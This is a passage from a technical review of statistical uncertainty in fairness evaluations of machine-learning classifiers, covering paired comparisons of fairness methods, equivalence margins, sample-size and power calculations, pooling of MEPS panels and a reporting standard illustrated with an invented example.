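Agrawal and colleagues were more pessimistic about fairness methods in general. They trained random forests on nine datasets, including MEPS, Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, and applied three methods to each: reweighing, equalized odds postprocessing, and NLinProg, their own postprocessing method, which can target other fairness criteria. Ten rounds of 10-fold cross-validation gave 100 train–test splits per dataset. For each split, they divided the fairness and accuracy of the model with the fairness method by those of the model without it, so the comparison was paired.

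On MEPS, Adult, the loan default data and the Framingham Heart Study, none of the methods reached the best possible fairness. In nearly all of the nine datasets, there were many splits in which fairness got worse after a method was applied. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that detecting a method's effect takes many more splits than researchers usually run.

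One split in which fairness gets worse is weak evidence that the method is harmful. Each test fold of a MEPS panel has only about 1,600 people. If a method truly reduced the TPR gap by 0.04, with the 10% disagreement assumed earlier, the measured gap would still grow in about 15% of folds. The average change over all splits is more informative than the number of splits in which fairness got worse, although the correlation between folds limits its precision too.

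Some of the failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that the methods weren't designed to equalize the metric used. The MEPS experiment judged fairness by false omission rates, but reweighing targets equal selection rates, and equalized odds postprocessing targets equal true and false positive rates. The result for NLinProg is more relevant because it can target false omission rates directly.

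Agrawal and colleagues also applied the methods at partial strength, and report that this gave fairer models than full strength in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method. They present this as a surprising benefit. If partial and full strength were equally good, partial strength would be fairer by chance in about half of the combinations, and more often if they tried several partial strengths and kept the best. Twelve of 27 is therefore no evidence that partial strength is better in general.

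### How rankings depend on the split and the dataset

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested four families of fairness methods and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets, using ten random splits of each into two thirds for training and one third for testing. No method was both fairest and most accurate on every dataset, and a single method's results varied greatly between splits. On the Adult dataset, a method by Zafar and colleagues seemed to offer the best balance between fairness and accuracy for sex, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much that Friedler and colleagues doubted whether it was the best choice. They recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits rather than just one.

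The Ricci dataset, from a legal case about firefighters' promotions, has only 118 people. If a third of them are held out for testing, the methods are compared on 39 people, so any ranking is mostly due to chance.

Friedler and colleagues used the same splits for every algorithm, which would allow a paired comparison. But their stability plots draw a separate rectangle for each algorithm, with sides equal to its standard deviations in accuracy and fairness. Comparing these rectangles has the same weakness as comparing intervals, since two rectangles could overlap heavily even if one algorithm was fairer in all ten splits. Readers can instead compute the difference in each split from the project's published results.

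They also found that many fairness measures are strongly correlated. One lucky sample can therefore improve a method's scores on several measures at once, so better scores on several measures are not necessarily independent evidence that the method is fairer.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark of inprocessing methods, measured how variable the disparities are before any fairness method is applied. These are some of their results for gender, in percentage points, with standard deviations over ten trials with different splits and seeds:

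| Dataset | People | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 19.7 ± 6.0 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| Census income | 195,665 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |

On German Credit, the spread is almost as large as the gap, so a method that does nothing useful could seem to remove most of the gap on one split. MEPS is not in the benchmark, but a single panel is between COMPAS and Adult in size. Han and colleagues also compared five papers and found that reported accuracy differed by up to 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. They attribute this to inconsistent data preparation and splits, which can make methods from different papers look different even without sampling error.

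Using many datasets can compensate for the small size of each. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) applies seven fairness methods and a baseline to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five seeds and splits for each. If each comparison had a standard error of 0.028, the average of 136 independent comparisons would have a standard error of 0.0024, which is small relative to an average reduction in disparities of, say, 0.04. The real standard error must be larger, because some combinations share a dataset and a method's true effect varies between datasets. Such a study can show that a method tends to work without showing whether it works on MEPS.

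### Recent comparisons of fairness methods

d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, present a search procedure that looks for random forests with high accuracy and a small selection-rate gap. They compare it with 26 baselines in 11 scenarios, each a combination of dataset and protected attribute, and test on 30% of the data. For one MEPS panel, 30% would be about 4,700 people, and the invented example's TPR gap would have a standard error of 0.036 on a test set of that size. A difference of 0.03 between two methods in one run would therefore mean little.

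Comparing a new method with 26 others in 11 scenarios on six fairness definitions gives up to 1,716 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about 86 would still be significant at the 5% level, half of them in the new method's favor. A consistent pattern is therefore more convincing than the number of significant wins.

FairRF returns a set of Pareto-optimal models for the user to choose from. According to the overview of the method, the validation data determine this set, but the section that defines the search objectives refers to the testing set. If the search used the final test data, the reported disparities would be too low. d'Aloisio and colleagues describe the final test set as unseen, so the reference to the testing set may be a slip.

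*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests Fairlearn's postprocessing method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, in eight evaluations, including one on the 15,830 people of MEPS Panel 19. The method reduced the selection-rate gap in nine of 14 model-dataset pairs where the gap was initially above 0.2. It worsened the gap in three of four pairs where it was initially below 0.05.

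Narla concludes that the method works best where the initial disparity is large. This is plausible, but noise would produce a similar pattern. A measured absolute gap near zero cannot fall much, and thresholds fitted to one sample will not exactly equalize the groups in another. One of the datasets has only 395 students. If half of them were selected, the selection-rate gap between the sexes would have a standard error of about 0.05, even with every student in the test set.

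All five failures among the high-disparity pairs became successes when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on held-out data. This suggests that small groups and overfitted thresholds, not the method itself, caused at least some of the failures. A fair comparison of the two sets of results would require the nine successes to pass the same checks.

Narla also found that the postprocessing software gave different results in otherwise identical runs, because its randomized predictions used a separate seed that nobody had set. Setting this seed let Narla reproduce every number exactly, but it does not reduce the test-sampling error.

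*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets users assign weights to eight fairness metrics and applies the approach to MEPS and three other datasets. Each new set of weights produces another model, so users who choose the weights after seeing test results will favor models that scored well by chance. The metrics compare average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, which is a statistical advantage because probabilities vary less from person to person than decisions with the same average. But two groups with the same average probability can have different shares of people above the decision threshold.

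Some studies test differences between methods by treating each run as an observation. For example, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) uses the Mann–Whitney test, which it describes as widely adopted in software fairness research, to compare 20 runs with a fairness method to 20 runs without it. The test ranks the results of both sets together and assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on random splits of one dataset reuse the same people.

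Repeating an experiment on more random splits of the same panel can make false positives more common. Suppose two methods are equally fair in the population and disagree on 10% of high users. A researcher tests both on the same random 20% splits of a 15,000-person panel, and training adds no variation. With 20 runs of each method, a significance test at the 5% level would give a false positive in about 8% of panels. With 100 runs, it would do so in almost 40%. The extra runs measure the difference within that panel more precisely, but as an estimate of the population difference, it has a standard error of 0.013 regardless of the number of runs.

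### Equivalence margins

Two methods can differ in fairness even when the measured difference is not significant. In the invented example, the paired interval for the reduction in the TPR gap runs from −0.016 to 0.096, so the adjustment could widen the gap slightly or remove nearly all of it.

To support a claim of "no difference", a researcher first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The data support equivalence if the whole interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. With a margin of 0.05, equal to about 10 of Group B's 210 high users, the possible conclusions include these:

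| Reduction in the gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.028 | −0.007 to 0.087 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.00 | 0.028 | −0.047 to 0.047 | Equivalent |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.075 to 0.125 | Different by more than the margin |

The first row is the invented example. It does support a weaker claim, that the adjusted classifier is not much less fair than the original. The lower end of the interval is −0.007, so with one-sided 95% confidence, the method has not widened the gap by more than 0.007. Without pairing, the 90% interval would extend 0.104 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide for any result to establish equivalence within 0.05.

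The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make any two methods equivalent. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) applies a preset margin of 5 percentage points in either direction to differences between groups instead of methods. The system it evaluates handles requests for an insurer's approval of treatment. The paper also divides the width of each confidence interval by the 5-point margin. An interval with a ratio above 2 is wider than the full 10-point range the margin allows, so it cannot establish equivalence even if the estimated difference is zero. Intervals for race and ethnicity were among the widest because some groups were small.

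Barrainkua and colleagues use a Bayesian version, the *region of practical equivalence*. They compute the probability that two methods differ by at most 0.01 in both accuracy and TPR gap, and the probability that one method is better on both. On Adult, a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one with postprocessing both had an accuracy of 0.805, but their TPR gaps were 0.05 and 0.14. The linear model had only a 30% probability of being better on both measures, despite its apparent advantage in the raw results.

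The analysis gives a 30% probability that the linear model is both fairer and more accurate, and a 69% probability that it is fairer but less accurate, so it is about 99% likely to be fairer. The 30% is low because the accuracies are nearly equal. A joint probability can hide a clear difference in disparity, so the probability for each measure is worth reporting as well.

Cruz and Hardt's claim would be easier to test if it included a margin, for example that no rival is more than 0.03 fairer than the postprocessed model at the same accuracy. With two groups in the invented example's proportions and 10% disagreement, a paired 90% interval on Panel 21 would extend 0.020 on either side of the measured difference. MEPS could support the claim with a margin of 0.03 for a rival whose measured advantage was below 0.01, but it could not support a margin of 0.01. With three racial groups, even 0.03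 might be too small a margin for MEPS to support.

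## How many people are needed and how to narrow the interval

Researchers can use the standard error formulas to calculate how many people they need for an interval of a chosen width, or to detect a gap of a chosen size. Detecting a TPR gap of 0.05 on a task like the MEPS one requires about 18,000 people in the test set, more than any one panel contains.

### Sample size for a chosen width or power

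Suppose each group has n positives and the 95% interval should extend w on either side of the estimate. Setting w equal to 1.96 standard errors gives

n = 1.96² × [t_A(1 − t_A) + t_B(1 − t_B)] / w²

When the TPRs are near 0.45, the bracketed term is about 0.495. An interval of ±0.10 then requires 190 positives per group, and an interval of ±0.05 requires 760.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when it exists. A test at the 5% level detects a gap if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap d is exactly that large, half of all samples will fall short. For 80% power, d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

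n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [t_A(1 − t_A) + t_B(1 − t_B)] / d²

For TPRs of 0.475 and 0.425, n is about 1,550 positives per group. If the groups are equal in size and 17% of people are positive, the test set needs about 18,000 people.

| True TPR gap | Positives per group for 80% power | Test people | 95% interval at that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 385 | 4,500 | ±0.07 |
| 0.05 | 1,550 | 18,200 | ±0.035 |
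| 0.03 | 4,310 | 50,700 | ±0.021 |
| 0.02 | 9,710 | 114,000 | ±0.014 |

Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take slightly more people than all three MEPS panels contain. Reaching 90% power takes a third more people than reaching 80%, and a design effect of 1.5 increases the number needed by half. Comparing two methods on the same people requires fewer people because the results are paired. If the methods disagree on 10% of high users, detecting a reduction of 0.05 takes about 630 positives per group.

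The test set in the invented example has 61% power to detect a TPR gap of 0.10, but only 20% power to detect a gap of 0.05. Low power also exaggerates the gaps that a study detects. A measured gap must be at least 0.087 to be significant on this test set, so if the true gap is 0.05, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of at least 1.7.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated audits of 16 disease models across 15 characteristics, such as race, insurance and housing. For each characteristic, they counted the diseases with a significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and of 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the audit could detect for that characteristic. The formula predicts an increase, but with only 15 characteristics, chance may account for part of it.

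Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes a similar number of people. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (2026) recommends calculating the power to show that the gap lies within a preset equivalence margin. For a margin of 0.05 and a true gap of zero, 1.64 + 1.28 replaces 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula, which gives about 1,700 positives per group. If the true gap is 0.02, the number doubles to about 3,400.

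### Unequal groups

If the smaller group has a share π of the people, and both groups have the same share of positives, the total rises by a factor of 1/(4π(1 − π)). For a TPR gap of 0.05 at 80% power, the numbers are:

| Smaller group's share | Total test people | People in the smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18,200 | 9,100 |
| 40% | 19,000 | 7,600 |
| 20% | 28,500 | 5,700 |
| 10% | 50,700 | 5,100 |
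| 5% | 96,000 | 4,800 |

The smaller group needs at least 775 positives, or about 4,600 people, no matter how large the other group is. Recruiting more people from the smaller group is therefore much more efficient than enlarging the whole sample.

### The smallest group with a detectable disparity

In very small groups, even the most extreme result may not be significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be for their Bayesian test to detect a disadvantage in selection rates. When 90% of people overall are predicted negative, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are predicted negative.

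With a flat prior, if the classifier selects none of a group's n members, the posterior probability that the group's true selection rate is at least 10% is 0.9^(n + 1). The test finds a disadvantage only if this probability is at most 0.025. The probability is 0.02503 for 34 members and 0.0225 for 35, so the group needs at least 35 members.

The test requires fewer negative predictions when they are less common overall. In a group of ten, it requires six if 30% of all people are predicted negative, eight if 40% are, and nine if 50% are. The limits also differ by direction. When only 10% of people are selected, the same calculation would count a group of one selected person as advantaged, but a group with no one selected would need 35 people to count as disadvantaged. An exact binomial test would raise these minimum group sizes to two and 36.

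A group of 35 is still far too small for an audit. If its true selection rate were 5%, half the rate for everyone else, the test would detect the disparity only when the classifier selected no one in the group, which would happen in 17% of samples.

Checking one group against a fixed standard requires fewer people. Himmelreich and colleagues show that the required group size rises as the measured rate approaches the standard. If a classifier finds half of a group's high users (a measured TPR of 0.50), ruling out a true TPR below 0.40 with one-sided 95% confidence requires 67 high users, and ruling out a true TPR below 0.45 requires 269.

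### Simulations with equal error rates

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated how large a gap can appear between two groups with the same error rate. They were concerned with education research, where one study had four Native American students and 831 White students. They generated true labels for 1,000 or 10,000 people and flipped each label with the same probability in both groups to create the predictions. They repeated each setting 100 times and reported the range of the middle 90% of results. With 10% of labels flipped, the ranges for the FPR gap included these:

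| Total people | People in the smaller group | Positives | Middle 90% of FPR gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30% | −0.115 to 0.188 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30% | −0.105 to 0.187 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 30% | −0.019 to 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | −0.023 to 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 40% | −0.024 to 0.037 |

Increasing the total tenfold barely narrowed the range when the smaller group still had ten people. With ten people in the smaller group and 5% positives, the range for the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) was −0.12 to 0.902. Such a group usually has one positive or none, so its false negative rate is 0, 1 or undefined.

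Choi and colleagues conclude that the error rate and the share of positives do not affect the variability much. But they compare in detail error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, which have the same variance, p(1 − p) = 0.09. At an error rate of 0.5, the range would be about 1.7 times as wide. The share of positives has little effect on the false positive rate's variability because most people are negative in every setting. For the false negative rate, the formula predicts a range 2.8 times as wide with 5% positives as with 40%.

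They also trained a logistic regression to predict which of 3,630 students would graduate, and tested it on 30% of them. The false positive rate was 0.679 for women and 0.616 for men. Newcombe's interval for the gap of 0.063 ran from −0.028 to 0.153. The test set had about 210 actual negatives of each sex. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 900 of each sex.

The gap in AUROC was 0.032, with a bootstrap interval from −0.004 to 0.069. However, each resample had 3,630 people, as many as the training and test sets combined. Resamples the size of the test set would give an interval almost twice as wide.

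The journal version, *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about small groups. It recommends using at least two fairness metrics and preferring confidence intervals to p-values.

### Guidance from clinical prediction

Medical researchers have developed similar calculations for testing a prediction model on new patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise choosing a target interval width for each performance measure, calculating the sample size each one requires, and using the largest. For a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, they calculated that 347 patients were needed for AUROC and 949 for the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough.

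Researchers warn against the common rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and the rule would be even less adequate for measuring fairness. With 100 positives in each group and TPRs near 0.45, the interval for the TPR gap is ±0.14.

Their main examples do not cover subgroups, but the procedure also applies to them. A researcher can calculate a sample size for each disparity and group, and the TPR gap for the smallest group will usually need the most people. For an existing dataset such as MEPS, the researcher can instead use the number of positives in each group to calculate the expected interval width before training any model.

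Few validation studies seem to have planned for subgroups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* applies a sample-size formula derived from the Wilson interval to studies of AI for detecting tuberculosis, and finds that 67% of the reported datasets may be too small to analyze men and women separately. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* encourages researchers to evaluate models by sex and ethnic group, especially when samples are large enough.

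### Pooling MEPS panels

The simplest way to get more test people is to train on Panel 19 and test on the other two panels. With the invented example's proportions, the results would be:

| Test data | People | 95% interval for the TPR gap | Power to detect a gap of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 3,000 | ±0.087 | 20% |
| Half of Panel 19 | 7,915 | ±0.054 | 45% |
| Panel 20 | 17,570 | ±0.036 | 78% |
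| Panels 20 and 21 | 33,245 | ±0.026 | 96% |

Pooling assumes that the disparity is about the same in every panel. If it is not, the pooled figure is an average that may not describe any of them. Suppose the true TPR gap is 0.10 in one panel and 0.04 in another of equal size. The pooled estimate will center on 0.07, and an interval of 0.07 ± 0.026 excludes both true gaps. Reporting each panel's gap next to the pooled one would reveal a large difference, but with panels of this size, a difference of 0.06 is only about 2.3 standard errors.

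Pooling adjacent years seems safer than pooling different places, though the evidence comes from a different task. Ding and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census survey data and tested them on each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the gap in selection rates between White and Black people stayed almost constant. When they trained on one state and tested on another, both measures changed unpredictably.

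### Moving to larger census tasks

Intervals are much narrower on the American Community Survey tasks. On the income task, Ding and colleagues measured a selection-rate gap of 17.7 percentage points between White and Black people, with an interval of ±0.2 points. The selection-rate gap in the invented example has an interval of ±2.5 points.

Relying on the census tasks assumes that findings about fairness methods carry over from one task to another. These tasks concern income, public health insurance, employment, commuting and moving house, and none of them predicts use of medical care. Even within the income task, the methods' effects varied by state. A preprocessing method reduced the selection-rate gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Postprocessing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A precise census result can show what a method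 does on that task, but researchers studying high users of care still need health data.

### Giving more data to testing

Testing on half of Panel 19 instead of a fifth narrows the interval from ±0.085 to ±0.054, but leaves at most 7,915 people for training instead of 12,664. The narrower interval applies to a model trained on less data, and that model may have a larger disparity than the model of interest.

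In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) measured this effect on the Adult data. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. If disparities on MEPS changed at the same rate, cutting the training data from 12,664 to 7,915 people would raise a gap of 0.10 to about 0.11. The narrower interval is worth that small increase, but the increase could be larger for a flexible model or a very small group.

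Cross-validation is often a better compromise than an even split. With 15,000 people, five-fold cross-validation gives a standard error of about 0.027 for the TPR gap after correcting for the dependence between folds, compared with 0.028 for an even split. It also trains each model on 80% of the data instead of 50%.

### Partial pooling across groups

When there are many small groups, a researcher can use the larger ones to improve the estimates for the smaller ones. *Partial pooling* moves each group's rate towards the average of all groups, and moves imprecise rates furthest:

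adjusted rate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own rate.

Suppose the average TPR is 0.46, τ is 0.05, and the classifier finds 9 of a group's 30 high users. The group's own rate is 0.30, with an interval of about ±0.18. Partial pooling gives that rate a weight of 0.23, so the adjusted rate is 0.42, with an interval of ±0.09. Halving the width without pooling would take four times as many people.

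Partial pooling assumes that the group's true rate comes from the same distribution as the others. If the classifier actually finds only 30% of this group's high users, the adjusted rate is too high by 0.12, and its interval, 0.34 to 0.51, excludes the true rate. Partial pooling can therefore hide the kind of unusually badly served group that many audits look for. It also needs enough groups to estimate τ, so it is of little use with only two.

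Ferrara and colleagues take a related approach, using priors from the training data. For a group of 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 in the Adult data, the strongest prior reduced the total width of the interval for the selection-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.17. But even the weakest prior moved the interval for 1,522 Black people from [−0.130, −0.097] to [−0.138, −0.114], shifting its center by about one and a half standard errors. These priors reflect true labels, not the classifier's predictions, so a narrower interval was not necessarily more accurate.

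### Unlabeled data

Researchers may also have data on many people whose outcomes are unknown but whom the model can still score for risk. Ji and colleagues, whose simulation needed 96,000 labeled people, propose a Bayesian method that uses this unlabeled data. It first uses the labeled people to estimate how risk scores relate to actual outcomes in each group, with partial pooling across groups. It then applies this relationship to the unlabeled people to estimate each group's error rates. On several standard fairness datasets, these estimates were more accurate than those from labeled data alone.

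As a simplified example of how much unlabeled data might help, suppose the researcher has data on an unlimited number of unlabeled people from the same population as the invented example, and uses only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. The researcher then knows each group's selection rate exactly, but must still use the 3,000 labeled people to estimate the shares of actual high users among those predicted positive and negative. The standard error of the TPR gap falls from 0.044 to 0.035, as if there were 60% more labeled people. Using the full risk scores and sharing information between groups can reduce it further.

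The method depends on an accurate estimate of how scores relate to outcomes, particularly for people predicted negative. In Group B, 7.7% of the people predicted negative are high users. If the method estimated 6% instead, Group B's TPR would appear to be 0.46 rather than 0.40, and the gap would appear to be 0.04 rather than 0.10. Adding more unlabeled people would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

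Every row in the MEPS benchmark already has a label, so the method could help only with outside records that contain the same variables.

### When more training data reduces the disparity

More test people make a disparity easier to measure but do not change it. More training people can change it, depending on its cause. Chen and colleagues divide the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

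difference = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

*Noise* (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables. *Bias* (B) here means the extra error when the model's typical prediction, over many training sets, differs from the best possible one. *Variance* (V) comes from predictions that change with the training set.

More training data mainly reduces variance, so it helps when a group's error rate is high because the training set included too few similar people. A more flexible model can reduce bias. If the groups differ in noise, equalizing their error rates requires either adding more informative variables or deliberately making predictions worse for one group.

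Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the error rates on Adult at different training sizes, averaged over 50 trials. By extrapolating these curves, they estimated that even with unlimited training data, the gap between men and women would be about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. Measuring such gaps also takes a large test set. On one 20% test split of about 6,500 people, the false negative rates were 0.448 for women and 0.388 for men, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.13.

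Ding and colleagues found that the TPR was 11.5 percentage points higher for White than for Black people on their reconstruction of Adult, which has 49,531 rows, and 14.8 points higher on a 2018 income task with about 1.6 million rows. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the larger gap may not be due to the extra data. But with so many rows, variance is unlikely to explain much of the 14.8-point gap.

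When the training set is small, more data can clearly narrow the intervals for minority groups. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated how precisely a logistic regression would estimate individual patients' risk of kidney injury. With 795 training patients and ethnicity among the predictors, the average 95% interval was 0.13 wide for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. With 511 patients and ethnicity left out, it was 0.17 for both White and Asian patients. The extra imprecision came from estimating a separate effect for each small group, and they found it much less of a concern with the full dataset of 20,413 patients.

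Chen and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups with unusually large gaps to decide which variables to add. In the Adult dataset, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs and 16% of high-earning men in the same jobs. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. One possible reason is that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help more than additional rows.

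## What a fairness result should report

Researchers can't always enlarge a test set, but they can show readers how precise their results are. Many results tables give only a disparity and an error bar, such as "0.06 ± 0.005 over five seeds". Readers can't tell from this which group the classifier serves worse, or whether 0.005 is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. Whichever it is, it measures only how much the disparity varies with the seed, not how much it would vary with a different sample of test people.

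Suppose the entry is the TPR gap of the adjusted classifier in the invented example, which finds 148 of 300 high users in Group A and 91 of 210 in Group B. A clearer version would be:

> The TPR gap between Group A and Group B is 0.06 (0.49 − 0.43), averaged over five models trained on the same data with different seeds. All five were tested on the same 300 high users in Group A and 210 in Group B. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.005. The 95% Newcombe interval, which reflects uncertainty from sampling the test people, is −0.03 to 0.15.

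The original entry looks like strong evidence of a disparity because the gap is 12 times the error bar. The fuller version shows that the true gap could be zero, or it could be more than twice the measured gap.

### A reporting standard

| What to report | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| People, actual positives, true positives and false positives in each group | Readers can recompute the rates and intervals, and combine the counts with those of other studies |
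| Each group's rate beside the gap | A gap of 0.10 can lie between 0.50 and 0.40 or between 0.12 and 0.02, and a method can close it by serving the better-off group worse |
| The signed gap, and which group's rate comes first | An absolute gap hides which group is worse off and is too high on average in small samples |
| An interval for the gap, with its method and level | Methods disagree when counts are small, and a 68% interval is only half as wide as a 95% one |
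| The source of variation that the interval covers | Variation over seeds can be far smaller than test-sampling error |
| The number of methods, settings, measures and groups tried, and how the researchers chose among them | The best of many results is partly luck |
| The paired difference between methods, with the number of people on whom they disagree | Separate intervals ignore the errors that the methods share |

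A study using MEPS should also state whether it used the survey weights and whether its intervals allow for clustering.

Wang (2026) gives much of the same advice in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, and also suggests choosing a few primary comparisons before seeing the results and treating the rest as exploratory, to limit chance findings. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara and colleagues ask auditors to report every measure they test, because reporting only the most favorable one could hide a disparity.

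The method of choosing among attempts matters as well as the number of attempts. For each of five models, the AIF360 tutorial notebook tries 50 decision thresholds and picks the one with the best balanced accuracy on the validation data. Because this choice doesn't use the test data, it doesn't make the test disparities look smaller than they are.

### A model report

The table applies the standard to the invented example. The intervals for the gaps use Newcombe's method.

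| | Group A | Group B | A − B (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,200 | 1,800 | |
| High users | 300 | 210 | |
| True positives | 150 | 84 | |
| False positives | 60 | 84 | |
| TPR | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 (0.012 to 0.185) |
| FPR | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.014 (−0.005 to 0.035) |
| Selection rate | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.082 (0.057 to 0.107) |
| TPR, adjusted classifier | 0.493 | 0.433 | 0.060 (−0.028 to 0.146) |

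The accompanying text could be:

> Before testing, we chose the TPR gap as our primary measure and 0.05 as the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The classifier finds a larger share of the high users in Group A than in Group B, but the true gap may be smaller than 0.05. We tried one fairness method at one setting. It reduced the gap by 0.040 (paired 95% interval −0.016 to 0.096), so we cannot tell whether it helps. The adjusted classifier found 14 high users in Group A and 14 in Group B that the original missed, and it missed 16 in Group A and 7 in Group B that the original found. All intervals account for the sampling of test people, but not for training variation, survey weights or clustering.

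The group rates show that about five sixths of the reduction came from finding more of Group B's high users, and the rest from finding fewer of Group A's.

### Thresholds, significance tests and intervals

Researchers disagree about when a measured gap should count as unfair. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times the other's. A threshold is easy to apply and accounts for the size of a disparity, but it ignores sampling error. In AIF360's notebook, the prejudice remover had a selection-rate ratio of 0.77 on the validation set and 0.84 on the test set, so the same model failed the rule on one random part of Panel 19 and passed it on another. If we ignore the survey weights and assume that the test set had equal numbers of White and non-White people, the confidence interval for the test ratio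 runs from about 0.76 to 0.93.

Ferrara and colleagues object that a fixed threshold treats a group of ten like a group of 10,000. They define a violation of statistical parity as a *significant* difference in selection rates, so the size of the gap needed for a violation adjusts to the size of the group. (They also describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates, which is a different rule. The invented example has a difference of 0.082 and a ratio of 0.53, so it would pass theirs and fail the original.)

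They argue that this removes the arbitrary threshold, but the significance level is also a choice. The TPR gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.025, so it is a violation at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. A significance test also doesn't measure whether a gap is large enough to matter. If two groups of 170,000 people each had selection rates near 10%, a gap of 0.0023 would have about the same p-value as the example's gap of 0.10.

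In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, the published version of their simulation study, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) explain why they prefer confidence intervals to p-values. Minority groups are often small, so a real disparity may not be statistically significant, and readers may mistake the result for evidence of fairness. Choi and colleagues also argue that no useful algorithm in education is entirely free of bias, so researchers should ask how large the bias is instead of whether it exists.

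Unlike a p-value alone, a confidence interval shows which gaps are compatible with the data. It does not make a small sample more reliable. When an interval and a test use the same standard error, the 95% interval excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05. Choi and colleagues misuse intervals when they suggest that a wide one containing zero might justify cautiously calling a model fair, because such an interval may also contain large disparities.

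Comparing a confidence interval with a stated margin accounts for both sampling error and the practical size of a gap. The table uses a margin of 0.05. Its second row is an example from Wang in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in the other. The last row is the gap between White and Black people on Ding and colleagues' census income task.

| Case | Gap (95% interval) | Above 0.05? | Significant? | Interval read against the margin |
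| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR in the invented example | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | Yes | Yes | A gap exists, but it may be within the margin |
| Selection rate, groups of 40 and 200 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | Yes | No | Unresolved |
| Selection rate, 170,000 people per group | 0.0023 (0.0003 to 0.0043) | No | Yes | A gap exists, but it is too small to matter |
| Selection rate, census income task | 0.177 (0.175 to 0.179) | Yes | Yes | The gap is larger than the margin |

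A fixed threshold gives the same answer for the first, second and fourth cases, and a significance test gives the same answer for the first, third and fourth. Using the interval and margin together distinguishes all four. This also works for the four-fifths rule. In the invented example, the interval for the ratio of selection rates is 0.44 to 0.64, entirely below 0.8, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the failure.

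The margin is still a judgment about how much disparity is acceptable, which statistics cannot settle. An interval also cannot determine what to do about an unresolved case. A significance rule in effect treats the classifier as fair until there is strong evidence otherwise, while a fixed threshold may label it unfair on weak evidence. Wang recommends responding to unresolved cases by collecting more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering precautions if the potential harm is serious. This seems the better approach because wrongly calling a classifier fair can have very different consequences from wrongly calling it unfair.

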